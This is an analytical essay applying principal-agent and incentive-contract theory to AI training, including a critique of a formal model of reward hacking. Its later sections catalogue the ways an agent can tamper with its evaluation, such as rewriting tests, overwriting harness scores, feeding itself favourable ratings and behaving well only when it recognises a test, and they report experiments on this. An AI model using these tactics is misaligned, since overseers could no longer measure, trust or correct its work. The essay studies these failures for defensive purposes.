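# AI agents that can change how they are evaluated: extending principal-agent models of training

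## AI training as a principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do work and cannot fully observe what the agent does. Shareholders rely on managers in this way, and homeowners on builders. Since the 1970s, economists have modeled how the principal should pay the agent when pay can depend only on an imperfect measure of the work. AI researchers have borrowed these models because training an AI system poses a similar problem. A developer wants good work but cannot specify or check everything that makes it good, so the developer trains the system on a score. Most of the models in both fields treat the scoring as fixed. A capable AI system may be able to change it, for example by editing the tests that grade its code or by misleading the people who rate its answers, and it is unclear how much of the theory holds in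 that case.

### The teacher and the test

When a school pays a teacher partly by pupils' test scores, the school is the principal and the teacher is the agent. The pay rule is an incentive contract, meaning that it is agreed beforehand and ties pay to something both sides can observe. The school can't observe every lesson, so much of the teacher's effort is hidden. Economists call this problem moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines it as a problem in which the agent's action is costly to take and others observe it imperfectly. Adverse selection is a separate problem that arises earlier, when the school is hiring and cannot tell which applicants can teach.

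Performance pay works well when a worker has a single task. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a mine owner who cannot see whether a worker digs hard. Hard digging brings a $2,000 find two times in three, and slack digging one time in three. Otherwise the find is worth $500. On a flat wage, the worker slacks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the large find is enough to get the worker to dig hard, which raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433 after the bonus.

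Teaching has more than one task, and here the standard reference is Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it does not. A bigger bonus makes basic skills more attractive to teach. If the two tasks compete for the same time and attention, some of the extra effort comes out of higher-order thinking, so the school should pay less per point than it would if basic skills were all that mattered. In slightly changed notation, the best rate of pay per point is

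a = (V₁ − V₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

V₁ and V₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's own marginal cost rises. r is the teacher's risk aversion, and σ² is the noise in the test. The denominator reflects an older result, that incentives should be weaker when the measure is noisy and the agent is risk-averse. The numerator contains the multitask result. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the second term subtracts the harm done to the unmeasured task. The best bonus is zero or negative if that harm is large enough. The case for a bonus is stronger when the tasks support each other, because C₁₂ is then negative.

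Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an extreme case in which the agent has one pool of attention and, apart from pay, cares only about how much of it he spends, not which tasks he spends it on. Any bonus for a measured task then leads him to spend all his attention on that task. Their example is a home renovation, where the client can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he takes care or gives helpful advice. If the job is worthless without the care, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no incentives, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. A fixed wage is useful here only because the proof assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, so the builder still puts in some hours and is willing to divide them as the client asks.

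Besides setting pay, the school can choose how to divide the work. It could give the easily measured subjects to one teacher with a strong bonus and the rest to another on a salary, as the same theory recommends.

### What the measure responds to

In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) analyzed contracts that base an agent's pay on something other than the principal's objective. Such contracts generally fall short of the best outcome, even when the agent does not mind risk. How far they fall short depends on how the measure and the objective each respond to the agent's effort. For example, test scores and learning may be closely correlated across pupils because able pupils do well on both, but scores can still be a poor basis for paying teachers if the easiest way to raise them teaches little.

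A made-up example illustrates the size of the loss. Suppose a unit of drill adds 3 to the score and 1 to what pupils learn, while a unit of explanation adds 1 to the score and 3 to learning. Effort on each activity costs the teacher half its square, and without a bonus the teacher makes no extra effort. If the school could pay for learning itself, the teacher would choose 1 unit of drill and 3 of explanation, for a net gain of 5 (the value of the learning minus the cost of the effort). Paid by score, the teacher drills three times as much as they explain, whatever the rate. The best rate is 0.6 per point, which gives a net gain of only 1.8. At any rate above 1.2, the effort costs more than the learning is worth, and the school would do better to abolish the bonus. Doubling the points for every question would halve the best rate and leave the net gain at 1.8.

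### From pay to training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score for a programming task may come from running tests on the code. No such test exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers often use a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. It outputs a number that is used in place of people's own judgements.

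| In the theory | In the school | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | School | Developer |
| Agent | Teacher | Language model |
| Hidden effort | Lessons nobody watches | Qualities of the work that the score misses |
| Performance measure | Test scores | Reward model, automated tests, human ratings |
| Incentive | Bonus | Update to the parameters |

Researchers now commonly compare AI training to a principal-agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) presents aligning AI with human values as a case of the principal-agent problem already studied in economics, law and political science. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the multitask version of the problem into a formal model of training.

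*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics of incomplete contracts to explain why a developer can't simply write a better measure. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee circumstances, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify everything. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may look complete, but it doesn't say what happens if the peas arrive rotten. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

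Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room with a person paid for the same job. If a vase is in the way, the person walks around it, knowing that breaking it would have consequences even if the contract doesn't mention vases. The robot's reward function has no implied terms, so the robot knocks the vase over. The contrast was sharper in 2018 than it is now, because a language model trained on human writing has absorbed much of this custom. But the score still omits the vase, so further training on that score does not reward the model for avoiding it.

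The lesson from the teacher example also applies to machines. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but has trouble rewarding courtesy, such as letting other drivers merge. The developer may need to weaken the rewards for speed before the unreliable rewards for courtesy have any effect.

### Where the mapping is loose

Employees arrive with their own preferences, and pay works by appealing to those preferences. A developer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle their goals should not conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this difficulty for the principal-agent comparison themselves. They reply that a conflict of interest appears as soon as the reward function differs from what people value and training has begun. The reply is fair, but pay and training still work differently. A training update changes the model's dispositions without giving it anything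 it could spend or refuse, whereas a bonus leaves an employee's preferences as they were.

A developer can sometimes serve a user better by setting rewards that exaggerate the user's preferences. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual training objective, which is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. The solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model answers a political question with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses those values as rewards and sets β to 1, the new model still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. Rewards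 of 0 and 3 cut that share to 31% and raise the user's average benefit from 1.23 to 1.69. Exaggeration helps here because the rewards adjust the starting model's probabilities, which heavily favour the slanted answer. However, very large rewards can drive the model into high-scoring but incoherent answers.

Training has no exact counterpart of the flat wage. The nearest is an equal reward for every answer, which leaves the starting model unchanged. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to drop the incentive therefore becomes advice to leave the model alone, which is only as good as the model's existing behaviour. The training formula also has no counterpart of r, the dislike of risk, but the distortion still carries over to training. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis, and Baker's result does not depend on it.

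Promising future reward to a model already in use is closer to an ordinary contract, but it raises the question of whether the model will respond to the promise, which economists seldom have to ask about employees. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring how much behaviour responds before assuming that it does.

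Developers also have powers that no employer has. They can store every parameter, restore last week's version, and give the same task to a thousand copies while varying one condition at a time. This weakens the assumption of hidden action, but only partly, because, as Rauba and colleagues observe, developers can read a model's parameters directly and still find it hard to work out what they compute. Companies that adopt somebody else's model are in a weaker position still. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model's degree of alignment as a hidden characteristic that the buyer has to uncover by screening, much as an employer screens applicants.

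The assumptions about the principal are more likely to fail in an AI laboratory than in a school. Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take and that some authority will enforce the contract. Few have an agent that is smarter than the principal. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that this literature is strong evidence against agency losses as large as some accounts of AI catastrophe seem to require. His argument has little force when the danger is an action the developer never thought of, because the models exclude such actions by assumption. It is easy to write a model in which a principal rewards lower carbon emissions, unaware that one way of lowering them would kill everybody, and the agent chooses that way. The result follows so directly from the assumptions that economists have had little reason to study it. Economists can use agency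 theory to work out the consequences of an unforeseen action once someone has added it to the model, but they would have to study a real system to learn whether it could take such an action.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that covers some of the same ground without the mathematics. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". The regularity may be genuine, but it depends on the institutions in force when people collected the data (Steele, 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*).

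The psychologist Donald Campbell stated Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The law thus covers damage to the process being measured as well as to the indicator. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) place Campbell's law closest to their adversarial category, in which agents know what the regulator will measure and act on that knowledge.

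This has happened in schools too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whom the authorities caught in 1989 passing out answers to the statewide test. Shifting effort from creative thinking to basic skills would at least have taught the pupils basic skills, but once they had the answers, their scores no longer measured even those. Campbell had earlier described a similar case in Texarkana, where private contractors paid to raise pupils' test scores taught them the answers to items on the final test. An outside evaluator discovered this.

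## A model in which the evaluation is fixed

Wang and Huang prove their main results for an AI agent that can game its evaluation system but can't change it. Gaming means raising the score by shifting effort toward whatever the score measures. The evaluation system is the tests, raters, reward model, code and records that turn the agent's work into a score. Wang and Huang let the agent change this system only in two conjectures near the end of the paper.

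### Five axioms and an objective

The model starts from five axioms, which Wang and Huang chose so that no alignment researcher would deny them.

1. Quality has N dimensions, and N is at least two. Code, for example, can be correct, fast and readable to different degrees.
2. The evaluation system registers only K of the N dimensions, with K smaller than N. The share K/N is its coverage.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation. Otherwise training would achieve nothing.
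4. The agent has a finite capability budget, B, to divide among the dimensions.
5. Tools bring new dimensions, and so do combinations of tools. With T tools, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, which counts one dimension for each tool and one for each pair that interacts. The constant α is the share of pairs that do.

Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ). Zero effort produces zero quality, and each further unit adds something, though less than the unit before. The principal's benefit is the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by a positive weight wᵢ. The score puts its own positive weight rᵢ on each dimension it registers. The agent then divides its budget as if to maximise a weighted sum of its own, with these weights:

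- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on an evaluated dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ on an unevaluated dimension

The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the agent relies on the score. When λ is close to 1, the agent follows the score, and when λ is close to 0, the agent follows the principal's aims as it has internalised them.

All the results depend on this objective, although it is not one of the axioms. Wang and Huang assume only that a language model chooses as if it computed such a sum. They propose checking this by varying the agent's budget and the cost of effort on each dimension, and seeing whether its choices stay consistent. To estimate λ, they would compare the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. That comparison could miss habits. A model that has learned in training to write long answers will probably write them whether or not anyone is scoring, and the estimate of λ would then be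 near zero despite the distortion.

### Effort moves to what the score registers

Suppose a coding agent's work has two dimensions: correctness, which automated tests measure, and readability, which nothing measures. The principal values them equally, so w = 1 for both. The tests also put a weight of 1 on correctness, λ is 0.5, and quality is 2√e on each dimension. The agent's weights are therefore 1 on correctness and 0.5 on readability.

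The agent does best when a little more effort would be worth the same to it on either dimension. An extra unit of effort adds about 1/√e to quality, so the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights, 1 to 0.25. It puts 80% of its budget into correctness and 20% into readability, but the principal would prefer an even split. With B = 20, the agent's split of 16 and 4 units gives the principal a benefit of 8 + 4 = 12, while an even split would give 12.65.

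The loss is only 5% because half of the agent's motivation still comes from the principal's objective. At λ = 0.9, the agent puts 99% of its effort into correctness and the benefit falls to 9.79.

Proposition 1 generalises the example. If coverage is incomplete and λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent puts no more effort into any unevaluated dimension than the principal would choose, and the principal ends up worse off than under the ideal division. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each dimension to the principal's, which is 1 − λ on every unevaluated dimension and higher on every evaluated one. If the agent gave some unevaluated dimension more than the ideal amount, it would have to give every other dimension more than the ideal amount too, because returns diminish and the ratio is at least as high on those dimensions. Its total effort would then exceed the budget.

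The proposition holds only if at least one dimension is evaluated, a condition missing from its statement. If none were, all the agent's weights would be the same fraction of the principal's, and the agent would divide its effort in the way that is best for the principal. The model also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. In practice, careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence, and Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps would reduce the distortion. They expect some of it to remain, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

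In a summary of this and earlier work, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the gap between score and quality "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". In this model the gap also depends on the agent, because it disappears when λ is zero.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang acknowledge that Proposition 1 is a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask result. They claim more novelty for a distortion index, D, which a developer could calculate before releasing a system. Dᵢ is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the principal's:

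- Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) on an evaluated dimension
- Dᵢ = 1 − λ on an unevaluated dimension

They use it to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. Raters often can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, so a reward model trained on their choices puts too much weight on pleasing the user. That dimension then has a high D, and the agent puts too much effort into it. The same explanation applies to padding if the score favours long answers and the principal doesn't.

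According to Corollary 1, if every dimension has the same production function, an evaluated dimension gets more than the ideal effort when D is above 1 and less when D is below 1. This is wrong, as an example with three dimensions shows. The principal's weights are all 1, the score's weights on the first two dimensions are 10 and 1.1, λ is 0.5, B is 3, and quality is again 2√e.

| Dimension | Weight in the score | D | Agent's effort | Ideal effort |
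|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5.5 | 2.87 | 1 |
| Second | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Third | Unevaluated | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |

The second dimension has a D above 1 but gets about a tenth of the effort it should. The corollary is wrong because it compares the agent's weight with the principal's one dimension at a time, even though all the dimensions share one budget. Here the first dimension takes nearly all of that budget.

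The correct condition is that a dimension gets more than the ideal effort exactly when Dᵢ is greater than μ*/μ°. Here μ* and μ° are the budget multipliers under the agent's and the principal's weights, meaning the value of one more unit of budget when the agent spends it as well as possible. At the agent's optimum, Dᵢwᵢ times the marginal quality of effort equals μ*, and at the ideal, wᵢ times the marginal quality equals μ°. The condition follows because marginal quality falls as effort rises. In the table, μ*/μ° is 3.25, and only the first dimension has a larger Dᵢ.

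The ratio can also be below 1. It is 0.79 in the coding example, which is why correctness gets too much effort even though its D is exactly 1. If the tests put a weight of 0.8 on correctness, its D would be 0.9 and the corollary would predict too little effort, but the agent would still spend 76% of its budget on correctness.

The index is still right about the extremes, because the dimension with the highest D always gets too much effort and the one with the lowest D always gets too little. The account of sycophancy therefore holds if pleasing the user has the highest D. But a developer who relied on the cut-off at 1 might wrongly conclude that the second dimension in the table was getting too much effort, and lower its reward.

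Calculating D may also be harder than Wang and Huang suggest. They would ask experts for the principal's weights and get the score's weights by differentiating the reward model. But a reward model takes text as input, so there is no direct way to differentiate it with respect to "readability". *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, includes a version of the distortion index, but it instead measures how well a set of test cases distinguishes good from bad on each dimension.

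Nadaf also compared two ways of ranking a reward model's internal components by how much they affect its score. The first adds up each component's contribution to the score, and the second swaps the component's activity between a better and a worse answer and measures how the score changes. The two rankings barely agreed, with average correlations of −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another. This doesn't refute the index, because components are not quality dimensions, but it suggests that full access to a reward model may not reveal what changes its score. Changing one quality of an answer at a time looks safer, and Wang and Huang recommend this for reward models whose internals are closed.

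The paper's second corollary states that two remedies, widening coverage and lowering λ, are complements, meaning that each is worth more when combined with the other. But the inequality given to support this implies the opposite, that lowering λ helps more when coverage is poor. The coding example, extended to many dimensions, is consistent with the inequality. Cutting λ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the principal's loss from 22.6% to 5.1% when the score covers half the dimensions, but only from 4.1% to 1.2% when it covers nine in ten. The corollary therefore doesn't give developers a reason to work on both remedies together, though they may have other good reasons to do so.

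### More tools, lower coverage

Proposition 2 applies to agents that use tools such as search engines, code interpreters and email. By the fifth axiom, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang assume that covering each dimension costs the developer at least some fixed amount. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions covered must fall toward zero as tools are added.

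For example, suppose every pair of tools interacts and the developer can cover five dimensions per tool. With 10 tools there are 55 dimensions and the developer covers 50 of them, or 91%. With 100 tools there are 5,050 dimensions and coverage is 10%. Wang and Huang think coverage will usually fall as developers add tools, because connecting another tool takes about the same work each time, while checking it against the existing tools takes more work as their number grows.

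The argument depends on the number of dimensions growing quadratically with the number of tools. Wang and Huang defend this by ruling out the case where no tools interact, since combining tools would then be pointless. They overlook the case where each tool interacts with only a few others. A calendar and a compiler, for example, may never need to exchange anything. If every tool works with five others, 100 tools bring 350 dimensions and 1,000 tools bring 3,500, so a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can keep up. The count also treats every interaction as one dimension, however little the principal cares about it.

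In the last part of Proposition 2, Wang and Huang infer from falling coverage that distortion worsens, and in the abstract they write that severity grows "without bound". They base the inference on the claim that distortion rises steadily as coverage falls, citing Proposition 1, which doesn't show that. The table below gives the principal's loss as a percentage of the best attainable benefit, with quality 2√e, λ = 0.5 and equal weights for the principal. In the middle column, the score always puts a weight of 1 on each dimension it covers. In the right-hand column, the score's weights always add up to the principal's total, so a narrower score puts more weight on each dimension it covers.

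| Coverage | Loss, fixed weight per dimension | Loss, fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

If each dimension has a fixed weight, the loss shrinks again once coverage is low, because the score then draws little effort and the agent's internalised aims determine the rest. The alarming prediction therefore also assumes that a narrow score influences the agent as strongly as a broad one. This assumption is plausible, since a training algorithm optimises whatever score it receives, but the axioms don't include it.

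Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether its work gets worse on the dimensions nobody evaluates. The nearest experiments show that the result would be hard to interpret. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six language models 500 factual questions each, with and without a related tool that the questions didn't require. Adding the tool cut the share of correct answers from 98.2% to 63.5%. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 99.4% to 23.4% although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could name an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The model had apparently misread what it was allowed to answer rather than moved effort toward a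 score, and a test of Proposition 2 would have to rule out such effects.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) varied the length of the job and kept the tools the same. Models took illegitimate shortcuts, such as inventing intermediate results, more often in longer chains of dependent tasks, with a sharp rise at five tasks. Thaman attributes the rise to criteria the model can't see, which the grader first applies at the fifth task. The experiment is weak evidence for Proposition 2, because the number of tools never changed and a shortcut is different from neglect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists neglect of unmeasured qualities separately from exploiting tests, exploiting reward models and manipulating the environment in which code runs, and it warns against pooling them into one rate.

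### One score for the whole job

Wang and Huang argue that Proposition 2 still applies if a developer uses a single reward model to grade everything the agent did, instead of evaluating each interaction separately. A grade is one number, so K = 1 however sophisticated the grader, and coverage is only 1/N. They add that an agent with one score can improve only in the direction in which that score rises fastest, and that nothing controls the other directions.

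The reply fails in their own model. Suppose the principal values three dimensions equally and the score is the sum of the three qualities. The score is a single number, but its weights match the principal's, so the agent divides its effort evenly and the principal loses nothing. The reply treats K as the count of numbers the evaluator reports, but in the model K is the count of dimensions that affect the score. If K counted reported numbers, every evaluation in the paper would have K = 1, because the agent always maximises a single sum.

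The data processing inequality, the theorem from information theory that the reply relies on, doesn't support it. The theorem states that processing a signal can't add information about its source, but it doesn't limit how much information one number can carry. And if the score tracks the principal's benefit, small movements in the uncontrolled directions leave the principal no worse off.

A single grade can still be a bad one. It should respond to each quality in the right proportion, and counting outputs can't show whether it does. ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Nadaf examined, rates an answer on 19 objectives and combines the ratings into one number, using weights that depend on the prompt. That number may cover a fairly wide range of qualities, or the weights may be badly wrong.

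Grading whole jobs also weakens the argument that checking every pair of tools takes too much work. A job that uses ten tools exercises 45 pairs, and software testers have long used this fact to cover every pair of settings with far fewer tests than there are pairs. The evaluator must still notice when a pair goes wrong, which may take most of the effort.

### Other models that hold the evaluation fixed

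Several economic models of AI agents from late 2026 explicitly assume that the evaluation is fixed. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, an assistant reports its own successes and earns a bonus for them. Independent checks each catch a false report with some probability, and the share of false reports can't exceed the probability that every check misses. With three checks that each catch half of false reports, the limit is one in eight. The paper lists "Verification is exogenous" among its assumptions, acknowledges that a real agent may adapt to the checks, and leaves that case to future work. If an agent learned to write false reports that all three checks miss, the limit would rise, though every step of the proof would still be valid.

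*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) allows somewhat more. The agent's hidden action can affect the evidence that monitoring produces, and the designer decides how much of that evidence to use. But the rule that links actions to evidence is fixed, and both the agent and the designer know the rule. The model could include an agent that deletes a log, provided the designer already knew how deletions show up in the evidence.

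*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a whole economy in which each firm's AI agent divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns a proxy score, for instance by passing tests without delivering the software. Market prices limit this diversion to some extent, because it reduces firms' demand for workers and lowers wages, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that reduces every firm's profits without affecting the agents' scores, which weakens the restraint. In the main model, the formula for the proxy score never changes. An extension lets owners tighten the evaluation by paying for verification, but the agent can't loosen it.

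A capable agent can do harm even when the evaluation is fixed. In Wang and Huang's model, a bigger budget always helps the principal as long as the evaluation stays fixed, but only because every unit of effort improves some quality that the principal wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, drop that assumption. Their agent chooses among policies whose outcomes may be very bad, and it maximises a fixed approximation of what the designer wants. Under their conditions, a random or simple policy is harmless, but a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the goal. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

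Some models do let the evaluator change. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), one AI system solves tasks, another audits it, and both adapt to the rewards that a principal sets. The model therefore determines how strictly the auditor checks, and the principal has to consider how both systems will respond when choosing the rewards. Because audits cost money, the principal prefers good work without an audit to good work with one.

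## How an agent can act on its evaluation, and which assumptions then fail

An evaluation system turns work into a score in steps, and an agent may be able to interfere with any of them. The work leaves evidence, such as a test log or the text that a rater reads. A scoring rule turns the evidence into a number. Feedback may then update the rule, as when developers retrain a reward model on new human ratings. In symbols:

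- evidence = O(work; φ)
- score = R(evidence; θ)
- next θ = update(θ, feedback)

Here φ describes how the evidence depends on the work, and θ stands for the settings of the scoring rule. Wang and Huang hold both fixed in their proofs.

### Gaming, obscuring and tampering

An agent's acts on its evaluation fall into five kinds, according to the part of this chain that changes.

- Gaming changes only the work. A coding agent neglects readability because the tests measure only correctness.
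- Obscuring also changes only the work, but in a way that makes the evidence less informative. The agent writes such tangled code that a reviewer misses its faults.
- Input tampering changes φ, so that the rule receives misleading evidence. The agent interferes with the timer that measures how fast its program runs.
- Rule tampering changes θ, or overwrites the number that the rule produces. The agent edits a test so that it always passes.
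- Feedback tampering changes the information that updates θ. The agent adds favourable ratings of its own work to the reward model's training data.

The three kinds of tampering come from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which counts feedback tampering as a form of rule tampering because both leave the system with the wrong rule. Separating the two is useful because an agent with no access to the rule's code may still be able to influence the people who train it.

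Their running example is a board game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants to give one point for each diamond and subtract one for each rock. In one version, the rule wrongly rewards rocks at first, and the agent can have it corrected by walking over a square that represents the user. Two other squares hold the rule's settings, and stepping on one switches the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its score sets both values to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, the altered rule gives 3 points where the intended rule would give −1. Everitt and colleagues also count avoiding the user's square as tampering, because the designer was relying on the agent to receive the correction.

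In another version, the rule is correct throughout, but it counts diamonds in the agent's field of view, which covers four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to the view by visiting a certain square, like taping a picture to a camera lens. It gets the highest score by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

Language models sometimes do the same in similar games. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests four models on a game in which the task is to water tomatoes, and one square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an average of 13.26 points, but its hidden score for real watering was only 3.41. But the prompt didn't explain the task, so the gap doesn't show that the model knew it was faking anything.

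The boundary between gaming and input tampering is hard to draw. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, propose a precise test. An honest action affects the evidence only through the state of the world that it brings about, so if two actions lead to the same state but produce different evidence, at least one of them has manipulated the measurement. However, it is hard to decide what belongs to the state. When an agent puts a picture in front of a camera, the picture is part of the world, and the camera shows it accurately. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider only the features that matter to the task, such as where the diamonds are, and ask whether the agent has changed the relation between those features and the evidence more than the designer intended. This criterion allows the agent to turn its head but not to tape a picture to the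 lens.

An agent can game a metric by exploiting it as it stands, or tamper with it by altering what causes it. A developer can respond to gaming with a better measure, but tampering calls for a system in which the agent can't control the measure, as Africa and Ting point out. The distinction therefore matters for the remedy, although Manheim and Garrabrant doubted that it matters for the effects they studied.

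*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts cases by what the model exploits: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator or the surrounding environment. It presents these as stages that models reach as they become more capable. The environment stage includes both rewriting tests and tricking cameras, which break different assumptions of the economic model. The order is also doubtful, since stepping on a square that makes tomatoes look watered takes less skill than fabricating a convincing argument.

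### What breaks in the fixed model

Wang and Huang rely on a fixed evaluation in at least six places.

| Assumption | Acts that can break it |
|---|---|
| The number of evaluated dimensions, K, is constant | Obscuring, rule tampering, feedback tampering |
| The score's weights, r, are constant | Rule tampering, feedback tampering |
| The score depends only on the quality of the work | Input tampering, rule tampering |
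| Comparing behaviour with and without evaluation reveals λ | Obscuring, any tampering |
| A developer can calculate the distortion index, D, before release | Any act that later changes K or r |
| Wider coverage helps the principal | Obscuring, any tampering |

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own harness, the code that runs them, scores them and stores the results. In one of its illustrations, a long and mostly harmless update contains two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. Such an edit is an extreme case of changing K and r, which all become zero because the score no longer responds to any dimension of quality.

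Taken literally, the fixed model predicts that tampering can benefit the principal. In the earlier example, a coding agent with 20 units of budget and λ = 0.5 neglected readability, which reduced the principal's benefit from 12.65 to 12. If the agent can use 1 unit to lock its score at the maximum, nothing it does afterwards affects the score, so only the principal's aims still guide its work. It divides the other 19 units evenly, and the principal's benefit rises from 12 to 12.33. This is hard to believe, because training rewards whatever the agent did on the way to a high score. Further training would reinforce the tampering and would no longer penalise bad work. The model makes this prediction because it treats λ and the agent's internalised aims as constants, which is reasonable only while the score still depends on the work.

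Reinforcement learning theory, like contract models, assumes that the score depends only on quality. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* explains that the theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, so the agent can raise its reward only by changing the world that the mechanism measures. But a general-purpose agent's environment includes the computer that stores the rewards. Treating tampering as one more dimension of quality doesn't repair Wang and Huang's model. The model requires the principal to put a positive value on every dimension, and the principal puts no value on tampering, so calculating D would involve dividing by zero.

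λ is harder to measure when an agent can recognise a test. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt models into taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. A developer who used this change in behaviour to measure λ would conclude that Fable 5.2 relies far more on the score, even though it cheated less in both conditions. The model may have inferred from the line that a different score applied, one that penalises shortcuts, whereas the definition of λ assumes a single score. The experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison used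 one environment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test is obscuring, because its test results reveal less about its ordinary behaviour. It is unclear how often this happens. Anthropic reported that, for the related model Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model judged that recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

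The distortion index can also go out of date, even if it was calculated correctly. A developer calculates it from the current reward model, but Everitt and colleagues let the next version of the rule depend on what the agent does now. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the score and the principal both put a weight of 1 on pleasing the user, so that D is 1. If flattered users then supply the ratings for the next round of training and the score's weight rises to 2, D becomes 1.5.

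Widening the evaluation's coverage doesn't always help, even in the fixed model. Wang and Huang add that it may be self-defeating if a capable agent degrades the evaluation faster than the principal can improve it. An agent that can overwrite the final score can also defeat a hundred tests as easily as one. More tests do help if the agent can't reach some of them. For example, a second clock in a separate system could expose the agent that interferes with its timer.

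### An extension that changes the subject

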